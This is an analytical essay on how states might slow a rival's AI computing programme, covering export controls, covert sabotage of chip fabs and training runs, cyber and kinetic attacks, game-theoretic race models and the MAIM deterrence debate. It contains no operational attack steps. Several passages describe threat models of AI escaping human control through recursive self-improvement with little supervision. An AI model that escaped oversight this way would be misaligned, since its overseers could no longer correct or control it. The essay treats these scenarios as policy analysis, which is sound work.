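# Slowing a Rival's Computing Programme: Sabotage, Denial and Preventive Attack in Technology Races

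## What it means to slow a rival's computing programme

Slowing a rival's computing programme means deliberately delaying another state's progress towards some computing capability, either by withholding what its programme needs or by damaging what it already has. States did this to each other's weapons programmes long before artificial intelligence (AI) mattered to them. They have since begun to target compute, the processing capacity available for training and running AI systems.

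A computing race is a competition between states to develop a more powerful computing capability first. A state that is behind, or fears it soon will be, can build faster, bargain with the leader, or try to slow the leader down. Building faster takes money, parts and skilled people, and the state is often behind because it lacks these. A bargain helps only if the leader keeps its word once its lead has grown. Disruption, meaning any deliberate act to slow a rival's programme, doesn't require the leader's consent or a stronger industry at home. But it adds nothing to the attacker's own capability, and it may provoke retaliation.

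The United States and China are the current example. Washington restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and an analysis in Lawfare considers the reverse case. If Chinese leaders concluded that American laboratories were close to a breakthrough and that China was moving too slowly, they could look for ways to hold the Americans back. Whether they expect a breakthrough soon is debatable. They might also prefer to leave the Americans alone, as Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organisation, points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Beijing could let American companies do the pioneering work, spy on the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research that China hoped to copy.

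### What a computing race runs on

A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists several limits on an AI programme, including computing power, frontier chip factories (fabs), advanced lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon), electricity, engineers and capital. Algorithms, the methods engineers use to train and run a model, are another limit. Losing some of these inputs would set a programme back for much longer than losing others.

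Chip production is the most geographically concentrated physical input to a computing programme and would be the hardest to replace. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable component, also happens largely there. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), moving these supply chains to the United States would take years.

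Data centres, which house thousands of chips each, are more numerous, but they depend on electricity and spare parts. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres and found that the time a site waits for power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. The researchers had permits and grid queues in mind, and the figure measures lost money, not lost AI progress. According to the research behind TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, losing one critical component can stop a site for months, and many of the generators and transformers come from China with long lead times. In a crisis, the attacker could also be the supplier of the replacement parts.

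Skilled people are also scarce. The Hoover Institution paper puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, and describes the supply of electricians and other skilled workers who can build data centres as much larger but still limited.

Knowledge is different because nobody can take it back. A fire does not destroy an algorithm that a hundred people understand, and the owner of a trained model can keep copies of its weights, the file of numbers that make it up, in many places. Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that even a state that agreed to delete its strongest systems would find it difficult to prove it had done so. They add that frontier training currently needs many thousands of advanced chips, which leaves it visible and open to sabotage. If a little extra training became enough to give an existing model a dangerous capability,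 a rival would have little warning and not much to attack.

### Four families of disruption

There are four types of disruption, from least to most hostile: denial of inputs, covert sabotage, open cyberattack and kinetic attack. The last three follow the escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The ladder is part of the paper's argument that rival powers will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM). Its lowest rung is espionage, which doesn't slow a rival by itself but can help an attacker choose targets. A more hostile method doesn't necessarily cause a longer delay, and refusing to sell a rival one type of machine may delay it more than a missile strike would.

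Denial of inputs means refusing a rival parts, machines or knowledge, usually through export controls. Only a state that controls a scarce supply, alone or with its allies, can do this. Denial is normally public because companies have to know the rules, but a supplier can also delay deliveries without announcing it. A government can lift a control overnight, but it cannot undo the ways the target has already adapted. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that China will pool its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its laboratories can stay nearly level with the Americans, and that it will conceal both its weaknesses and its strength.

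In covert sabotage, the attacker hides its role and, preferably, the damage itself. Insiders or hackers might tamper with a chip factory, or degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues liken this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Any state with a capable intelligence service can try, and it need not be expensive. In the research that TIME described, one attack costs as little as $20,000 and idles a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The published version omits the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The outcome of AI training is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a poor result need not look like an attack. Once the owner discovers the damage, it can often restart the work from an earlier saved copy. The attacker may be unable to use the same method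 again, and Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage would stay possible as each side fixed its security weaknesses.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes a form of sabotage that does no physical damage, in which information operations stir up existing local resentment of data centres and of the power and water projects that serve them. This is sabotage only in a loose sense, but where the wait for power already determines how fast a site opens, a stalled permit can delay the opening just as a damaged transformer would.

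In an open cyberattack, the attacker does not try to hide the damage. It might disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, which the operator would notice at once. Identifying the attacker takes longer, and a government can deny responsibility or work through proxies. States with serious cyber forces can mount such attacks. The harm lasts until the operator can replace what broke, whether by restoring deleted software from backups or by getting parts for burnt-out machinery.

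A kinetic attack destroys things physically, with missiles, bombs or drones for example, and has not been hypothetical since the strikes on data centres in 2026. Many states could hit a single building in a neighbouring country. Very few could bomb AI facilities in the United States, and none could do so anonymously, as Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Physical damage takes the longest to repair, especially at a chip factory.

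### Prevention, pre-emption and deterrence

A state attacks preventively because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and pre-emptively because it believes the rival is about to attack. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be lawful, whereas a merely preventive one usually is not. Attacks on an AI programme would nearly always be preventive, since a training run is not an imminent attack. A leader that already had a decisive technology might also attack to stop others from catching up.

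Would-be targets try to deter such attacks in two main ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation whose harm to the attacker would outweigh any gain from the attack. Deterrence by denial (a separate idea from the denial of inputs) makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. Targets pursue it through active defences, concealment, hardened buildings, spare sites and the capacity for reconstitution, which means rebuilding or replacing what the attacker destroyed or withheld, often in a more protected form.

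Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial both have gaps in computing. Punishment deters only an attacker who expects to be found out, and a covert saboteur probably does not. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a losing state either, which Mueller compares to a chess player glad to trade a rook for a queen. Deterrence by denial requires the defender to spend on protection in advance, and it assumes that attacking also takes resources. An attacker that needs very few has little reason to hold back, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

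### Delay and the unobserved alternative

Success in this strategy means delaying the date on which the target reaches a stated capability. The delay is T₁ − T₀, where T₁ is the date on which the target reaches that capability after the disruption and T₀ is the date on which it would have done so otherwise. Outsiders may eventually learn T₁, but T₀ can only be estimated, so any figure for the delay is also an estimate.

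The size of the damage is a poor measure of how much an attack slows a programme. Suppose a strike destroys a data centre that takes twelve months to rebuild, but the site would have waited another nine months for its grid connection anyway. The strike delays the programme by three months. The delay is shorter if the owner can move the work elsewhere, and there is no delay if the project was going to fail for lack of a better algorithm.

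Large projects tend to run late, so an analyst who uses the target's own schedule as T₀ is likely to overestimate the delay an attack causes. An attack may also prompt a government that had treated AI as one priority among many to start a crash programme, which could bring T₁ before T₀ and make the delay negative. Rebuilding in a protected form helps the attacker, at least for a while, because it takes longer. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

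A lagging state also has to consider how far an attack would delay its own programme. A strike on a supplier that both sides use would hold up the attacker too, and might leave the gap between them unchanged. Even T₁ is uncertain with AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so two governments may disagree about whether the target has reached the capability.

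### Why some strategists think the stakes are higher now

A delay of a year or two matters most to people who think the race has a finishing line. They usually place it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most mental tasks, or at superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all of them. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have since moved earlier.

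The argument that a lead in AI could become decisive depends on AI automating AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human pace. If this workforce sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival one year behind would in effect be ten years behind. The leader could also use this capacity to develop weapons. It might learn to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works, and so neutralise its rival's nuclear deterrent. They compare the result to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. To a government that believed this, delaying a rival by a year just before the acceleration would be worth far more than delaying it by a year today, and sabotage could seem less dangerous than letting the rival gain such a lead.

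The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the claim that better research would bring dominance. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against an opponent that could use decoys, random movement and systems cut off from any network. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in beforehand. New ideas also require engineering, production and training before they change a battlefield. Fearon accepts that an early lead could help a state seize marginal territory or disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The dispute is therefore about whether a lead would threaten a nuclear power's survival. Other sceptics expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

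Even if Fearon is right, leaders may still attack, because they act on what they believe about the technology. But Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, which would reduce the risk of a preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a strategy that does not depend on settling the question. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without staking its security on winning the race or slowing it.

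### What kinds of evidence exist

Theory can show when an attack would make sense for a state that weighs losses and gains. In RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race, for instance, outcomes depend on whether states accelerate, given the advantage they see in being first and the risks they see in hurrying. Such models are weak because their conclusions depend on those perceived gains and risks, which nobody has measured.

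Case histories, mostly of attacks on nuclear programmes, involve real states under pressure. But they are few, many come from wartime, and Barnett and Scher suspect that much of the record of past sabotage is still classified. A bomb programme also differs from an AI programme in what it needs and in how easily it can replace losses by copying.

Embargoes on computers and chips create natural experiments by cutting off some countries while leaving others supplied, which lets researchers compare the two groups. The comparison is always imperfect because the countries differed before the embargo and because the target usually responds by raising its own spending, which makes the effect of the embargo hard to separate from the effect of the response.

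Unlike the other methods, simulations produce both T₀ and T₁, the first from a run without the attack and the second from a run with it. But both dates depend on the same assumptions about how fast the number of chips grows and how fast algorithms improve, so an error in those assumptions can distort the difference between the dates.

Records of actual attacks on computing infrastructure avoid that problem, but victims have reason to play down the damage, and attackers have reason to exaggerate it or say nothing. War games and survey experiments instead study how people respond when a rival pulls ahead or strikes, but their participants don't have to live through a war if they choose badly.

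## Theory: when disrupting a rival is rational

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept, so two governments should normally be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each expects 0.4 from war, and both would do better with any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may hide how strong or determined they are to get a better deal, or they may be unable to commit to a deal they would later want to break.

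States' inability to make binding promises, which political scientists call the commitment problem, is most dangerous when power is shifting. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise, so a declining state may prefer to fight now.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a declining state, A, faces a rising state, B, over an endless series of periods, here called years (Fearon uses the labels the other way round). Each year B demands a share of a prize worth 1, and A either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize every year from then on. B would win a war with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability, p₂, in any later year. War reduces A's payoff by c, and A values next year's benefits at δ times this year's, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

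If A fights this year, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. If it waits, the most that B can offer is the whole of this year's prize. From next year B will demand as much as A will tolerate, which leaves A with only what it could get by fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c] to A, and war is worth more when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

So A attacks if B's rise is large compared with the cost of war. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, owning the prize for ever is worth 10, and A would attack at any cost of war below 4. The formula assumes that A would still be willing to fight after its decline, which is true here only at costs up to 2. At higher costs, B could take everything after A's decline, so A would compare the value of attacking now, 5 − c, with one year's prize, which is worth 1. Neither government has misjudged anything in this example. B would pay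 A not to attack, but it cannot pay enough before the balance of power changes, and A cannot rely on payments after that.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in preventive wars, in pre-emptive attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and in disputes over sources of power. In each case, peace breaks down because power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size, because a state that declines slowly can accept a little less each year, whereas a sudden shift leaves the rising state no time to compensate the declining one.

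In a computing race, disruption that turns a rival's sudden breakthrough into a gradual rise would weaken the motive for war, but disruption that only delays the breakthrough leaves the same problem for later. Advanced chips are also a source of power, so a leader that sells them to a rival as a concession makes the rival's later demands harder to resist.

The condition is less useful for explaining actual wars than it may seem. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ends in war is close to explaining why a tossed coin lands heads. The inputs are also disputed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the commitment problem to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops it. Fearon is sceptical. In his chapter in the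 volume by Kreps and colleagues, he compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

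In the 1995 model, secure nuclear forces keep p₂ close to p₁ when a state's survival is at stake, and they make c enormous. The case for preventive war therefore fails on both sides of the inequality, though less clearly when the dispute is over marginal territory. Fearon also considers the opposite assumption, that AGI could do anything physics allows. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI work everywhere at once, since nobody could trust even their own government with the result.

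### What a delay is worth

Most disruption stops well short of war, and the calculation is then simpler. Suppose that a disputed benefit is worth 1 a year. A holds 0.5 of it now and will hold only 0.2 once B breaks through next year. Each year of delay saves A 0.3. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a delay of n years is worth

0.3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) = 2.7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Now suppose that B may find out and retaliate, causing A a loss of 5, which is half the value of having the whole benefit for ever. A should go ahead only if the value of the delay exceeds the chance of retaliation multiplied by 5.

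| Length of delay | Value to A | Highest chance of retaliation worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.27 | 5.4% |
| 2 years | 0.51 | 10.3% |
| 3 years | 0.73 | 14.6% |
| 5 years | 1.11 | 22.1% |
| 10 years | 1.76 | 35.2% |
| For ever | 2.70 | 54.0% |

At a 10% chance of retaliation, a two-year delay is barely worthwhile, and at 20% A needs a delay of five years. If retaliation is more likely than not, A should leave B alone unless the attack would stop B almost permanently. These figures also assume that the attack works. If it has only a 50% chance of delaying B by two years, its expected value is about 0.26, and a 10% chance of retaliation outweighs that. The case histories and simulations are the evidence on whether real attacks cause delays this long.

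The case for attacking is much stronger if A can use the delay to win the race. Suppose that B's breakthrough slips by two years, and that A makes its own breakthrough a year before B's new date and then holds 0.8 of the benefit for ever. The same two-year delay is then worth 5.13 to A, ten times as much as before, and A would attack even if it were certain to suffer retaliation that reduced its payoff by 5. Nearly all of this value (4.86) comes from the assumption that A would keep its lead permanently. Two governments could therefore agree about how long an attack would delay B and how likely B is to retaliate, and still disagree about whether to attack, because only one of them believes that the winner would keep its lead.

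### When the target's programme is hard to see

Fearon's model takes B's rise as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, treat it as a choice in which B decides whether to invest in a new military capability and A decides whether to attack. If A can see the investment clearly and would respond with war, B has no reason to invest, so there is neither a power shift nor a war. If A gets only an imperfect signal, B may invest secretly, hoping to finish before A notices, and A may attack on weak evidence, sometimes against a state that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro use the theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

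The worked example shows that even weak evidence that a rival's programme exists can be enough to make an attack rational. Suppose an attack would delay a real programme by two years, which is worth 0.51 to A, but carries a 5% chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 5, so the expected loss is 0.25. A should attack if it thinks the programme is more than about 49% likely to exist, so it could rationally attack despite a roughly even chance that there is no programme to destroy.

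AI programmes are harder to judge than most. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical, so a government could verify a rival's restraint only by looking into the rival's military and economic secrets. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees about speed, because competition already pushes companies to neglect safety and security.

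Transparency is the better supported half of Kreps's proposal, since it removes B's hope of finishing in secret and the risk that A attacks by mistake. A may still have a motive for a justified attack, however. For deterrence to work as Debs and Monteiro describe, B must also believe that A will attack if B continues its programme but not if B stops. A government whose economy depends on AI may be unwilling to stop.

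### Sabotage in contests

Economists have studied sabotage mainly among employees and firms. In Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), workers compete for a promotion. The winner earns W₁ and the loser W₂, and a worker can improve the odds either by working harder or by spoiling a colleague's work. Workers add sabotage until the last bit costs them as much as it brings in, which is the point where

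(W₁ − W₂) × increase in the chance of winning = cost of a little more sabotage.

A wider gap between the prizes thus encourages both harder work and more sabotage. Lazear advised employers to narrow the pay gap where workers can sabotage each other, even if they then work a little less hard.

Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found this pattern in Spanish football after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Teams attacked more but also obstructed their opponents more, and the number of goals did not change.

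Kai Konrad showed in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000) that sabotage is mainly a problem in small contests, because the saboteur alone makes the effort while the target's other rivals share the gain. Suppose that each of n equally strong contestants has a 1/n chance of winning and that one of them eliminates another. With two contestants, the saboteur's chance rises from 50% to 100%. With three, it rises from 33% to 50%, and with five only from 20% to 25%. In a crowded race, most of the gain from attacking the leader therefore goes to states other than the attacker. When several states fear the same leader, each would prefer that another took the risk.

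*Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler (2015), adds that contestants tend to aim at the strongest rival, which gives a strong contestant reason to hide its ability or stay out. This closely fits a race for AGI between two powers, which has few serious contestants, a visible leader and, some strategists believe, an immense gap between first and second prize. But in the economic models, contestants know what the prizes are worth, and an employer or a league sets the prizes and could narrow the gap. States have no such organiser and would have to negotiate a narrower gap themselves.

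Denial of inputs has a closer parallel in Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant firm can profit by making its competitors' inputs more expensive, for instance by persuading suppliers not to deal with them. The competitors then produce less, and the market price rises. The firm gains even if its own costs rise too, as long as the price rises by more. It can do this without driving anyone out of business and without the period of losses that a price war would bring.

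Export controls work on the same principle, since a government may accept lost sales at home if the rival loses more. But Salop and Scheffman's firm collects the higher price itself, while under an export control chip companies lose sales and the state gains a strategic benefit that nobody can measure. The companies therefore have good reason to lobby against the policy or look for ways around it.

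### Models of the AI race

Most formal models of the AI race are used to study whether a danger that threatens everyone, such as losing control of the technology, would lead rivals to slow down voluntarily. These models do not include sabotage.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out the RAND model that treats acceleration as a choice. Two identical countries simultaneously choose between baseline development and an accelerated path that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, in Lazear's notation. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Both countries suffer a loss r if either accelerates, because the danger is shared.

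Accelerating against a slower rival therefore brings a benefit of (0.5 − x)(W₁ − W₂) and a loss of r. When the benefit is greater than r, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. When the benefit is smaller than r, they are in a coordination game, in which joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. With W₁ = 10, W₂ = 2 and x = 0.25, the benefit is 2, so restraint becomes possible once r exceeds 2. But however large r is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it will suffer that loss either way.

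The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar boundary with a shorter argument. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. Winning is worth w, losing is as bad as winning is good, and with probability q the winner loses control and both sides suffer a loss of d. If the rival pauses, building is better than pausing only when (1 − q)w > qd, that is, when q is below w/(w + d). Above that point the game is a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if both pause, but each will build if it doubts the other. A government that thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good should prefer a mutual pause if it puts the risk above 10%. The essay responds to commentators who claim that an agreement would make sense only if the risk were well above 50%, which is true only if losing control would be no worse than winning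 would be good.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is the same kind of game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. These assumptions make racing attractive, but the paper argues that they also make it self-defeating, because a race would increase the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the superintelligence and of damage to liberal democracy. A shorter version of the case, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, notes that nuclear weapons already let states strike infrastructure anywhere in the world. A rival that expected to lose everything could therefore respond with force.

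A much bleaker conclusion comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, who models the last stage of a race already under way. Two states each decide when to deploy AGI, which is worth V and costs I to deploy. The system turns out to be safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a ruin that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

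follower: −(1 − π)D.

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. Deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. In the range between these thresholds, which Tan calls the suicide region, states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, the region runs from 2 to 12. If D rises to 100, the upper limit rises to 102 but the lower one stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring any state from deploying.

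Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a state that refrains from striking first survives. It suffers the harm of war only if it strikes first, so greater harm makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's cancellation and the coordination game rest on the same arithmetic, though they seem to contradict each other. In the RAND model, r also drops out when the rival is going to accelerate anyway. The shared danger gives a state reason to hold back only if doing so could prevent the disaster. Tan assumes that it could not, because somebody else will deploy at once with the same chance of failure. Abraham and colleagues and the stag hunt essay allow for both sides holding back. Tan's assumption is plausible in the final weeks of a close race, but much less so years earlier or when one side is far ahead.

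Each of the models in the table has two players. Only Root's, discussed below, includes sabotage as an ordinary move.

| Work | Moves | Payoffs | Result | Assumption that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated development | First and second prize, less a shared cost if anyone accelerates | Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game | Careful development by both avoids the shared cost |
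| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Build or pause | Win, lose or shared disaster | Stag hunt above a certain risk | If both pause, nothing happens |
| Katzke and Futerman | Race or cooperate | Decisive advantage, set against threats to survival | Trust dilemma | States put survival above victory |
| Tan | Deploy or wait | Winner takes nearly all, both suffer ruin | Deployment at an expected loss | The rival will deploy if one waits |
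| Root | Cooperate or sabotage | Cooperation by both gives the highest growth | Mutual sabotage | Sabotage pays whatever the other side does |

Playing the game repeatedly helps only under some conditions. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can cooperate because each fears punishment in later rounds. But AGI would end the game, so Abraham and colleagues add a probability p that it does not arrive in a given round, and smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If p is close to 1, the countries can sustain restraint as long as joint restraint yields better interim returns than a joint race. As AGI appears to draw nearer and the stakes seem higher, p falls and future punishment becomes a weaker deterrent, so restraint is harder to sustain.

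### Adding sabotage to the models

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as possible saboteurs. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant policy for each country, so both sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Only accumulating shared risks, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

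Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model, whereas it can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. A longer game generally gives each side more chances to punish, but it also gives an early advantage more time to grow.

A small change to the RAND model shows why sabotage is tempting. Suppose both countries are developing AGI carefully and one can shift a share s of the chance of winning from its rival to itself. It gains s(W₁ − W₂) and expects to lose k to retaliation. With prizes of 10 and 2, shifting a tenth of the chance is worth 0.8. The shared loss r does not appear, because neither country has accelerated, so fear of catastrophe does not deter sabotage. Only retaliation or a smaller gap between the prizes can. If both countries sabotage each other equally, the odds return to even and each has lost k without gaining anything, which is a simple version of Root's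 result.

Sabotage could also have the opposite effect. Suppose that each country attacks only if the other accelerates, and that the attack restores even odds. The accelerating country then gains no advantage and still incurs r, so both countries prefer restraint, even if the prize for finishing first is so large that they would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to achieve this with their deterrence scheme, MAIM, but critiques such as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argue that the threat may not be credible. In the model, at least, deterrence requires each country to detect acceleration in time, to be able to attack without intolerable consequences for itself, and to refrain when its rival complies, because a rival that is just as likely to be sabotaged when it is careful as when it is reckless has no reason to be careful.

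A leading state might also sabotage a rival to gain time for safety research, or claim that as its reason. Tan argues that if a state could verify that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, it would be free of the pressure to deploy first and could weigh the risk of ruin on its merits. Sabotage could force such a delay. But Tan warns that a lagging state that learns how close the leader is may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. A state that has just been attacked would have even more reason to do so.

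In Tan's model, a state that believes it is more careful than its rival has an additional incentive to deploy first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between their chances of success. The same belief would also be a reason to sabotage the rival. Both states may sincerely believe they are the more careful one, and their reasons to act on that belief grow stronger as the danger grows.

Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to deploy early by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If the follower receives a share S of the benefits of a safe AGI, the threshold for deployment rises to I/[(1 − 2S)π], and at an equal split neither state has any reason to hurry. In the numerical example with D = 10, a share of about 45% would be enough to make competing states wait as long as a planner who counted the losses of both. Like Lazear's narrower pay gap, sharing would also weaken the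 motive for sabotage. But the commitment problem arises again, because the winner would have to keep its promise to share when it no longer needed to.

### The security dilemma

Even a state that attacks purely to defend itself has to consider what the target would learn from the attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind and everyone may end up worse off. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give.

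Disruption makes this worse because it directly reduces the target's security. The attacker may intend only a limited delay until both sides can agree on safeguards, but the target will see a hostile state damaging its economy. It may infer that the attacker considers the technology decisive. A government that had doubts about AGI could lose them after seeing a rival take risks to stop its programme.

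The coordination game gives a measure of the harm. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability b gains (0.5 − x)(W₁ − W₂) − br by accelerating. With the earlier prizes and r = 4, it should hold back only if b is above 50%. If the target put the chance that its rival would hold back at 60% before the attack and puts it at 40% afterwards, it should now accelerate, although the technology, the prizes and the danger have not changed. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the attack would do no such harm, because the target was going to race anyway. Any argument for disruption therefore depends heavily on the belief that the rival is already racing as hard as it can, and disruption tends to make that belief true.

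A longer delay may not make up for a more hostile rival. In the earlier example, A loses 0.3 a year once B breaks through, so an attack that postpones the breakthrough by two years is worth 0.51. If B remembers the attack and later leaves A only 0.1 of the benefit instead of 0.2, A loses 0.73 in present value, which is more than it gained from the delay, even without retaliation.

How strongly the target can respond depends on what it lacks. More money and political attention will speed up a programme that was short of funds, but they cannot quickly replace machines that only one country's firms make. Denying the target a scarce input may therefore hold it back for years, even as it makes the target more determined. Sabotaging something the target can easily rebuild strengthens its determination just as much but causes much less delay.

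## The debate over mutual threats of AI sabotage

An attack tends to leave its target more hostile and more determined. A threat that deters without being carried out would avoid this. That is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025 and named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). If every power expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none has much to gain from making one.

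Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the case six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and answered several critics.

### Why a stalemate should follow

The argument starts from the fear that nuclear weapons might no longer deter a state that alone had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise speed more than any particular weapon, because a state that turned research into weapons much faster than everyone else would stay ahead whatever the others built. The others also could not rely on its promises, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

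A project that went wrong would threaten the same states. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to dominance is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. People would supervise very little of this work, so the developer might lose control of the result. Even an ally that trusted the developer's intentions would have reason to worry. So other states would have a motive to intervene whether they expected the project to succeed or fail.

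Hendrycks and Khoja think states could act on this motive because AI projects are easy to damage. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have lax security. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could correct these weaknesses, but only by diverting time and money from the race.

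In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney trace the remaining steps for the United States and China, assuming that the Americans lead. China threatens the American project because it would rather risk war than accept American domination. The United States would rather give up some AI development than fight, so it slows down, probably through an agreement that binds both countries. Neither country has to trust the other, because each can sabotage the other's project.

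Wildeford and Delaney, who work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubt several of these steps, starting with the idea that superintelligence means domination. They argue that AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, and that China was only about six months behind when they wrote. China might also steal an American model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible second strike. An unsigned comment beneath their article replied that the size of the gap is what matters, and that a lead of a few months could become very large if recursive self-improvement sped up research. The commenter counted theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But theft leaves the leader's project intact, and a state that can copy each new model has less reason to risk a war by attacking the laboratory that makes it.

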